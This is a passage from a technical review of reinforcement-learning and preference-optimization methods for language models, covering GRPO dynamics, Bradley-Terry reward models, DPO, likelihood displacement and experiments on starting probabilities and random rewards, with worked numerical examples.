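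Their explanation of the loss also rests on a covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit. If every token has its own logit, this equals the covariance between advantage and S. *PEAR* (2025) summarises the finding as showing that high-probability, high-advantage updates reduce entropy, which matches the first row of the toy table. Wang and colleagues object that the calculation needs advantages for tokens the policy didn't sample, which are hard to estimate in practice. Their formula needs only the sampled token's advantage and the probabilities the model has already computed.

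The two groups therefore agree on the mechanism. The fitted curve is weaker evidence, because performance rises and entropy falls over the same run, and many curves could link them. The curve also can't be a general law. In the three-output example, the policy's entropy is about 0.05 while its expected reward is stuck near 0.5. Before the expected reward can reach 1, entropy must rise to about 0.7, when the mediocre and best outputs are equally likely, and then fall again.

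Changing the training method can also move a model off the curve relating performance to entropy. Wang and colleagues skipped the updates with the most extreme effects on entropy, but only for outputs with negative advantages. Entropy stayed higher than with ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 16.9% to 19.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 53.0% to 60.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model. If performance depended on entropy alone through a fixed curve, the higher-entropy models should have scored lower.

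## Training on human preferences

A person who compares two answers usually just picks the one they prefer, rather than producing a number as a unit test does. To train on these choices, developers have to turn them into a reward or find a loss that uses them directly.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 is

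P(y_1 beats y_2) = exp(r(x, y_1)) / (exp(r(x, y_1)) + exp(r(x, y_2))) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means the higher-reward output is preferred 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

To fit a reward model, developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over many pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one. This loss is two-class cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to the reward difference d is σ(d) − 1, which is again the prediction minus the target.

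The formula assumes that the odds of one answer beating another multiply. If A beats B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C at the same rate, then A must beat C 90% of the time (9 to 1). Real groups of raters can violate this assumption. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of rewards can reproduce that cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward.

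In the fitted rewards, disagreement among raters can look the same as a slight preference that they all share. If 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B, the fitted difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if every rater chose A 60% of the time.

Even with perfect data, the learned rewards can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a bad answer to another. Raters compare outputs for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every reward for that prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that this is harmless for training with a KL penalty, because adding the constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

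The scale of the rewards matters, and it depends on how consistently raters choose. If raters are careless, their choices move closer to even odds and the fitted differences in reward shrink, even if their preferences are just as strong.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a reward in hand, developers often maximise the expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. For a given prompt, define

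π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. It is the reference model's distribution with each output's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty strength.

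Take three outputs with reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Output | Reference | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.01 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Expected reward | 0.11 | | 0.32 | 0.83 | 1.81 |

At β = 0.5 the weights are 1, e² = 7.4 and e⁴ = 54.6. Halving β squares each weight, so a modest change in the penalty can raise an output's probability from a quarter to more than half. A low β also makes it easier for the policy to exploit mistakes in the reward.

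At the regularised optimum, two outputs with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio. The plain policy gradient without a penalty can widen that ratio, so the loss of variety comes from the training process, not from the regularised optimum.

An output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect in practice. For example, an output with a probability of 10^−20 needs a reward advantage of 46β to become as likely as all other outputs combined.

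The formula describes the target, which training may not reach. At the start of the example, the second output's logit grows about four times as fast as the third's (0.080 against 0.019), because the policy produces the second output more often. At the regularised optimum, however, the third output's logit increases more than the second's for every β. Stopping a run early is therefore not equivalent to using a stronger penalty.

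### GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards

The same formula gives a solvable model of GRPO. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, assumes that every round of training finds the exact optimum for the current advantages and the KL penalty, without clipping. If the previous policy succeeded on a prompt with probability p, GRPO's normalisation puts the advantages of right and wrong outputs 1/√(p(1 − p)) apart, so the odds of success after round n are

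p_n/(1 − p_n) = [p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] × exp(1/(β√(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + κ)))

where κ is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The success probability thus follows a recurrence, and a value that the recurrence maps to itself is a fixed point.

With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, the success probability p rises from 0.20 to 0.75 in the first round, then falls to 0.72 and 0.70 and settles at 0.68. It falls after the first round because the advantages shrink as p approaches one half, while the penalty is always measured against the original model. A second stable point lies almost exactly at 1, but only a policy with a success probability above roughly 0.93 would move towards it.

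Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above p_ref. This follows from the recurrence because the exponential is always greater than 1. The proof that training converges to a fixed point applies only if training starts close enough to that point and the recurrence isn't too steep there. With p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5, the success probability jumps to 35%, drops back to 0.15%, rises to 14% and keeps alternating.

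In an experiment on GSM8K, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters went from 21% to 37.5% accuracy on test questions. Success on some questions climbed quickly to 1, success on others oscillated, and questions that the model never answered correctly at first hardly changed. These patterns fit the theory qualitatively, but the final accuracy was much lower than the theory predicts. At the experiment's β of 0.1, each exact round would multiply the original odds of success by at least e²⁰, about 500 million, so almost every question with any initial success should have ended near 100%. Real training evidently stayed far from the optimum of each round. Mroueh proves that the error in the final success rate is at most twice the accumulated error of the rounds, but here that error was large.

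*Predictable GRPO* (2026) takes the fixed point as given and models how training approaches it. The model includes inertia from the optimiser's momentum and a delay from slightly outdated samples, so the success rate behaves like a damped spring. When the damping is heavy, the model produces the smooth, saturating curves that other researchers had fitted to GRPO runs.

### Direct preference optimization

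Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for the optimum in the other direction. If every reward corresponds to an optimal policy, a policy also defines a reward,

r̂(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

up to the term β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term, which nobody can compute for a real model, cancels. The result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

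L = −log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))

Both obstacles to differentiation have gone. The outputs are fixed text from a dataset, so there is no sampling step, and the scorer's judgement is already in the choice of y⁺ and y⁻. Training is ordinary backpropagation, with the gradient

−β σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) [∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x)]

The bracketed term raises the preferred output's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor in front of it starts at β/2 and shrinks as the preferred output's implicit reward rises above the rejected one's. When the preferred output's reward is higher by 2, the factor is 0.12β. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

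"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO with a learned reward did, and it matched or improved on PPO in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

DPO has the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the comparisons cover every output. The second condition fails if the dataset in the three-output example with β = 0.5 compares only the second and third outputs. Minimizing the loss then fixes the ratio of the third output's probability to the second's at 0.82, but doesn't constrain the first output's probability. Probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26 minimize the loss, and so do 0.98, 0.011 and 0.009.

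Real preference datasets are extremely sparse, so a given pair usually appears only once, with one winner. The loss on such a pair reaches zero only when the ratio becomes infinite, so that loss alone sets no finite value at which the ratio would stop growing.

### Likelihood displacement

Because the loss depends on the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected one's, it can fall while the preferred output becomes less likely. If the preferred output's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the rejected one's from 0.2 to 0.05, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 4, and other outputs gain a total of 0.25. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

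The experiment produced the effect in a simple setting. Each model saw one prompt with a statement and had to agree or disagree in a single token. Each model went through one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO training on one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest drop during DPO training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
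|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The displacement comes from shared features. If each token's logit could change independently, the gradient would raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others alone, so the preferred token's probability would always rise.

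A toy version has two features, agreement and emphasis. Let the token vectors be (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No" and (−2, 1) for "Never". Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the features h in the direction of the difference between their vectors, which is (1, −1). Taking dot products, a step of size 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. (Training also changes the token vectors, which raises the logit of "No" directly and can outweigh this effect.)

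For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a score called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) from the features that the model computes at each token. They sum these features over each of the two outputs, take the dot product of the sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred output's sum. The derivation treats the features as free parameters, which they aren't in a real model, so the score's usefulness depends on how well it predicts.

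The score predicted well how training would change the probability of the preferred outputs. The test used groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, sorted by score. Preferred outputs lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one output in a pair into the other did not predict these changes.

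In one experiment, training models solely to refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer. Each model generated two answers per request, and a judge model selected the preferred one, favoring refusals. For over 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs contained similar answers, like "No" and "Never". After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

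Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the decline and raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term for the preferred answer also prevented the decline but raised the refusal rate less.

Other explanations point to the supervised stage before DPO. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument from later work by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO must lower the preferred outputs' likelihood, because their average log-ratio to the reference model equals minus a KL divergence. This is true if the reference model already produces outputs with the same distribution as the preferred ones, as it would after a perfect supervised fit to them, but not in general. For example, if two outputs each start with a probability of 0.5, training can raise the preferred one to 0.8 and lower the other to 0.2. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that had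 skipped the supervised stage, so that stage can't be the only cause.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies the term in the DPO gradient that lowers the probability of the rejected output. For a single token k, lowering log p_k changes the logits in the direction p − e_k, just as a negative advantage does, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most.

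The table starts from probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and takes one step of size 1 against a single token.

| Token | Before | After penalising the third | After penalising the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.956 | 0.882 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Penalising the unlikely token halves the probability of the second token, which was not part of the comparison. Penalising the likely token raises the probability of both others. Therefore, when the model is penalised for an output it hardly ever produces, nearly all the probability that other outputs lose goes to its most likely output.

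Ren and Sutherland prove for logistic regression that when only the negative gradient acts on a single token, the rejected token must lose probability and the most likely alternative must gain it. The other tokens tend to lose probability too, and this trend is stronger when the distribution is peaked and the rejected token is unlikely. In a language model, the push towards the preferred output also affects the result. For one-token answers to the same prompt, the p terms in the two gradients, which represent the model's predicted probabilities, cancel exactly. Longer answers have different contexts after the first token where they differ, so the terms no longer cancel.

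Their measurements fit the account. During DPO on a fixed dataset, the model assigned less probability to the preferred answer, the rejected answer and all the similar answers they tracked. The decline was worse after longer supervised training, which makes the distribution more peaked. They suggest the probability goes to whatever the model was already most likely to write, which could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) likewise found that the probability of the preferred program fell when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning.

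A policy gradient can penalise an output only when the policy samples it, so a token with a probability of 0.01 is penalised about once in a hundred samples. DPO can penalise a rejected output every time its preference pair comes up in training, however unlikely the output is.

### Implicit reward models

Any language model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, with r̂ as the reward. An explicit reward model computes its reward by applying one extra layer to the features h of the finished output. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* The table gives the share of new pairs that each kind ranked correctly. Rewordings are paraphrases and translations of chat answers, or a second set of mathematics problems.

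| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, other set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward usually generalises worse when the wording changes, but it did better when a model trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

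They argue that the first pattern arises because the implicit reward depends on the particular tokens. Suppose outputs are one token long and training changes only the final layer. A DPO step then changes only the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. The reward difference between two tokens that never appeared in training does not change, and accuracy on them is exactly 50%. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs learns a direction in feature space, which can apply to new tokens with similar meanings.

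In a small test with agreeing and disagreeing answers, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the training answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance. In the implicit models, raising the probability of one wording had lowered that of its paraphrases.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a rival explanation, which holds that the model has a harder job because it must learn to do both. The model can rank right answers above wrong ones by a margin δ while multiplying the total probability of the right answers by at most exp(δ/β), so a negligible probability stays negligible. They also trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that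 visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, although the model couldn't generate a single correct cycle.

Gokul Swamy and colleagues argued that DPO usually does worse than RLHF because checking answers is often easier than writing them. The cycle experiment rules out this difference in difficulty as the reason for poor ranking, but it doesn't refute their claim about the trained policies.

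### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Ranking accuracy is an incomplete measure of how useful a reward model is for training. A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly but give them all nearly the same reward, which makes the policy's gradient vanish. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if rewards vary little over the starting policy's outputs, both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly.

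In the earlier example, the policy produces three outputs with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, which is the correct order. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, which swaps the best two. With exact gradients and a separate logit for each output, the true reward at first rises about 13 times as fast under the second model, because that model gives very different scores to the two most likely outputs. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, reduces this ratio to about 4.5.

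The less accurate model's advantage is temporary, because it eventually leads the policy to the second output, which has a true reward of 1, while the accurate model leads it to the third. If the policy started by choosing evenly between the second and third outputs, the less accurate model would move it in the wrong direction from the first step. The best reward model therefore depends on the starting policy, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also proves.

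In the comparison above, explicit reward models separated preferred outputs from rejected ones more widely than implicit reward models did, which may give them a second advantage in reward training. However, the separation was measured on benchmark answers, while the theorem concerns answers the policy itself generates.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the variance is largest when the policy succeeds half the time. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested this by training on the prompts with predicted success rates closest to one half. With the same number of generated tokens, accuracy on mathematics problems improved by 1.7 percentage points for one small Qwen model and 0.8 for another. Standard GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these results, so choosing prompts for their variance helped only slightly.

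### The case for on-policy training and the reply

The squeezing effect is a reason to train on outputs that the current policy produces. These outputs are more likely under the policy, so penalizing them distorts the probabilities of other outputs less. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason DPO often works better on a model's own samples than on answers from other sources.

Fresh samples also let training correct unwanted shifts. If training starts to move probability from "No" to "Yes", an on-policy method will soon sample "Yes", and an accurate scorer will give it a low reward. A fixed dataset that compares only "No" and "Never" has no examples that could reverse the shift.

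Defenders of DPO reply that the problem comes from particular gradients, which developers can control. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that process images and text, attributes it to rejected answers that already have a low probability under the model. On these pairs the loss is small, but DPO's weighting often doesn't shrink the gradient enough. The paper concludes that squeezing isn't inherent in preference optimization. *MaPPO* weakens the push against the rejected answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions of high curvature, along which negative gradients make errors grow quickly, and reduces it with an optimiser that avoids those directions.

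They can also point out that displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, and in the refusal experiment, the two responses in most pairs meant nearly the same thing.

That experiment also weakens the on-policy argument, because its pairs came from the model itself. Answers sampled from the model being trained are likely under that model, which reduces squeezing, but they also tend to be similar to each other, which increases displacement. The model generated the pairs only once, before training began, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if new pairs had been sampled during training. Once the model began to comply with unsafe requests, new samples would have included compliant answers for the judge to reject.

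The repairs to the DPO loss limit how much probability shifts away from the preferred answer, but the dataset still contains no judgement of the outputs that gain it. Developers can get these judgements by sampling new pairs from the current policy and labelling them during training, but this requires the generation and scoring that DPO was designed to avoid.

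## Experiments with a known starting model or a known true reward

In an ordinary training run, developers don't know exactly how often the starting model would produce the behaviour they want, and they can't calculate the true reward. If the model doesn't improve, the cause may be that it hardly ever samples a good output, or that the scorer rewards bad ones. Researchers can separate these causes by building tasks in which they control how likely the starting model is to produce the behaviour, or can compute the true reward. Such tasks are simpler than real ones, so the results may not fully apply to real training runs.

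### Raising and suppressing a starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce one film quote, which compares life to a box of chocolates. They first used supervised fine-tuning to change how often each model produced the quote. To raise its probability, they trained one copy on film quotes, with this quote making up 20% of the samples. To lower it, they trained another copy to maximise its cross-entropy on the quote. They then trained the models with a reward of 1 for an output that contained the quote, minus up to 0.5 for extra text, and 0 for any other output.

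The table shows how often each model produced the quote in 10,000 samples.

| Model | Version | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Raised | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Raised | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% |
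| Qwen3-8B | Raised | 42.8% | 100.0% |

All the suppressed versions started and ended with a success rate of zero. The unmodified Qwen2-7B's success rate stayed flat for about 40 steps before the model learned the quote. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate started near 0.5% and rose about twentyfold, but Clay and colleagues still count it as a failure.

Those two models differ in size and generation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting probability. Comparisons between versions of the same model are better evidence. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, learned nothing when its starting probability was zero, while a fine-tuned copy that started at 42.8% learned the quote perfectly. The copy differs in other ways too, though, since it had been trained to write film quotes in general.

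Clay and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a problem from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly 3.92% of the time before training and reached only 10.2% when trained with a pass-or-fail reward. Qwen2-7B started slightly lower but learned the quote almost perfectly, so there is no single starting probability above which training works.

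### Partial credit for a quote and a mathematics problem

A dense reward gives partial credit for coming close. For the quote, Clay and colleagues used the edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target. The reward was 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer text. One output can then score higher than another even when neither contains the quote, so a group with no successes can still supply a gradient.

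Partial credit raised the final success rate of the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B from 10.0% to 48.8%, and that of Qwen2-1.5B from 0.71% to 7.0%. It did not help the models that started at zero. For the version of Qwen3-1.7B whose starting probability Clay and colleagues had raised, partial credit led to fewer exact matches than the pass-or-fail reward did. The quote has 68 characters, so an output with one wrong letter receives a reward of 0.985, and correcting that letter adds only 0.015.

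A language model with 32 billion parameters judged each solution to the mathematics problem, checking for five milestones, such as finding the correct relationships between x and y. Later milestones earned more, and all five together earned 0.6. The correct answer earned 1, while 118, the result of counting (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. The judge also deducted 0.3 for repeating the same reasoning without progress and 0.5 for leaving out the required answer format.

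| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before | Pass-or-fail reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Partial credit made a large difference to the unmodified model. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours that the starting model almost never produces, contrary to the view that reward training only selects among existing abilities. The result supports a narrower claim, that partial credit helped training reinforce a correct answer the starting model could already produce. A model that is right 3.92% of the time has about a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 128 attempts.

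The suppressed model is closer to a test of learning something new, and it never gave the right answer. Its average reward still rose to about 0.6, which Clay and colleagues interpret as relearning through intermediate steps. But a policy that answered 118 every time would also earn 0.6, so the model may have stalled on a mediocre output, as in the exact-gradient examples of Shang and colleagues.

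Clay and colleagues also knew the solution to this one problem, so they could write the scorer's milestones, near-miss rule and penalties to fit it. A developer with thousands of unsolved problems would need a scorer that can detect progress without a known solution or rules written for each problem.

### A game with a known prior

A pretrained model's starting probabilities come from a training history that nobody controls. To avoid this problem, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) created all the training data themselves for *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on 9 million text games.

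In a typical game, the player has to open a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message. If a fraction ν of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key is

ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

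For ν = 0.05, this probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability exceeds 44%. The best policy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

A scripted player generated the games, switching at random with exactly the probability in the formula. The trained models copied this closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reward training changed these figures to 10% and 77%. Both moved towards the extremes because a reward for opening the chest favours choosing the better tool every time.

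To make switching rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the scripted players with players that kept using the key until it had failed four times, when switching was too late to matter. In the training data, the share of decisions after two failures that used the hammer ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. They trained on nine rules like the one for the chest, each with its own obstacle and usual tool.

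Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some of them. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had evidently learned to switch after failures in general, and this spread to the untried rule through the shared parameters.

When the switch appeared in 1 in 232 decisions or fewer in the data, none of 90 runs learned it. Training reduced the switch's small starting probability by a quarter to a half, because the key still earned rewards in games with normal locks.

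### Counting successful groups

At first, whether a run learned to switch seemed to be a matter of chance. Runs with the same settings could end in opposite ways, so running an experiment like Clay and colleagues' only once per setting can be misleading. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found a number that predicts, before training begins, how likely a run is to learn to switch.

For problem i, let q_i be the probability that one attempt by the starting model switches in time and wins. A group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − q_i)^N. If every problem appears r times, the expected number of successful groups in the run is

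D = Σ_i r (1 − (1 − q_i)^N)

and the fitted probability of taking off is

P = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

This gives a run a 50% chance when the expected number of successful groups is about 35, about 10% when it is 10, and about 90% when it is 80.

The formula counts a group once, however many of its attempts succeed, which explains why group size changes the odds even when the expected number of winning attempts stays the same. Suppose 5% of the locks have changed, and an attempt on one of them has a 2% chance of switching in time and winning. A budget of 102,400 attempts covers 25,600 problems in groups of four. About 1,280 of those problems have a changed lock, and about 99 of their groups should contain a success. In groups of 256, the same budget covers only 400 problems. About 20 of them have a changed lock, and nearly all 20 groups should contain a success. Both runs should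 produce about 102 winning attempts, but the formula gives odds of 96% for groups of four and 25% for groups of 256.

The table shows the results of the experiments. "Common" means the switch appeared in 1 in 23 decisions in the training data, and "rare" means it appeared in 1 in 232.

| Switch | Group size | Problems and budget | Runs that took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4 | Standard budget | 9 of 10 |
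| Common | 16 | Standard budget | 9 of 10 |
| Common | 64 | Standard budget | 3 of 10 |
| Common | 256 | 400 problems, standard budget | 1 of 10 |
| Common | 256 | 1,600 problems, four times the budget | 6 of 10 |
| Common | 256 | The same 400 problems eight times, eight times the budget | 10 of 10 |
| Rare | 4, 16 or 64 | Standard budget | 0 of 30 |
| Rare | 4 | Four or eight times the budget | 15 of 20 |

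The last row matters most for the idea of a minimum starting probability, because a switch that looked impossible to learn became learnable with more attempts. The formula gives 15.1 successes for those 20 runs, almost exactly the observed number. However, its two constants come from a fit to 400 runs that appear to include these 20, so this isn't an independent forecast.

Repeating problems helps more than the formula predicts. In a test with a fixed number of groups of four, 6 of 10 runs took off when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 or 64 times. The formula predicts about six in every case because it uses the starting model's success rate, but the model gets better at a problem as it practises. Restarting has the opposite effect because it discards this progress. With the same total budget, 9 of 10 unbroken runs took off, but only 3 of 10 did when divided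 into eight restarts.

The figure of 35 is specific to this game and this way of training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the learning rate, the optimiser, the form of GRPO and the model size, and repeated seven of their tests in each setting. The number of successful groups always predicted the result better than the number of successful attempts or distinct solved problems. But runs needed two to three times as many successful groups with a lower learning rate or plain SGD, and about 50% more with a strong KL penalty or when advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation.

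Their largest model had 85 million parameters, and every rule in the game shared the same pattern, which could be why learning spread so completely. They also tested OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on the game. It won only 60% of games with normal locks, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they couldn't test the count with this model.

Counting the groups that contain a success still helps to interpret the quote from Clay and colleagues. With groups of eight, about 25% of groups contain at least one success when the starting probability is 3.52%, compared with about 4% when it is 0.48%. By this reasoning, the "failed" model may only have needed a run about seven times as long.

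### Random rewards

Training can improve a model even when the reward ignores the quality of its outputs, so success does not always depend on sampling and rewarding good ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The same kind of training often failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families.

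*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that a random reward contains no information about correctness. The average policy gradient is therefore zero, so the improvement must come from another part of the training process or from the test.

Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping as a reason random rewards can favour tokens that are already likely. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the ratio of its new probability to its old one is clipped at 0.8 and 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the token's gradient becomes zero once its probability falls below 0.72. If the advantage is positive, the cutoff is 1.08, so clipping never limits the increase. Random advantages can therefore raise the probability of likely tokens more than they lower it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often reasons by writing code without running it. The frequency of this behaviour rose from 65% to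 over 90% under random or otherwise uninformative rewards, and Shao and colleagues treat it as a useful behaviour that clipping amplifies.

Clay and colleagues varied the range of training prompts, giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 diverse chat prompts. Training on the mathematics prompts reproduced the improvement. Training on the chat prompts hardly changed accuracy on one mathematics benchmark, reduced it on another, and sharply increased the entropy of the outputs.

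The narrow set also damaged OLMo 3, whose accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32% in 400 steps. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. With the broad set, all three abilities collapsed at around step 400.

Clay and colleagues attribute this to the starting model. A policy samples its likely answers most often, so those answers get most of the rewards that are high by chance. Repeating a few prompts then makes these answers more likely, which helps if they are mostly right and hurts otherwise. However, likely answers also get most of the rewards that are low by chance. Suppose a policy has two outputs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the sampled output gets an advantage of +1 or −1 at random. One policy-gradient step on the logits with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the average probability of the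 likelier output from 0.900 to 0.897. So sampling alone doesn't explain why a policy would increasingly favour answers that were already likely.

Clipping doesn't fully explain the pattern either. In Clay and colleagues' OLMo runs, the samples always came from the current policy, so clipping should have had no effect, yet entropy still fell slightly on the narrow set. The narrow and broad sets also differ in subject, size and amount of repetition, so the experiment can't show which of these matters.

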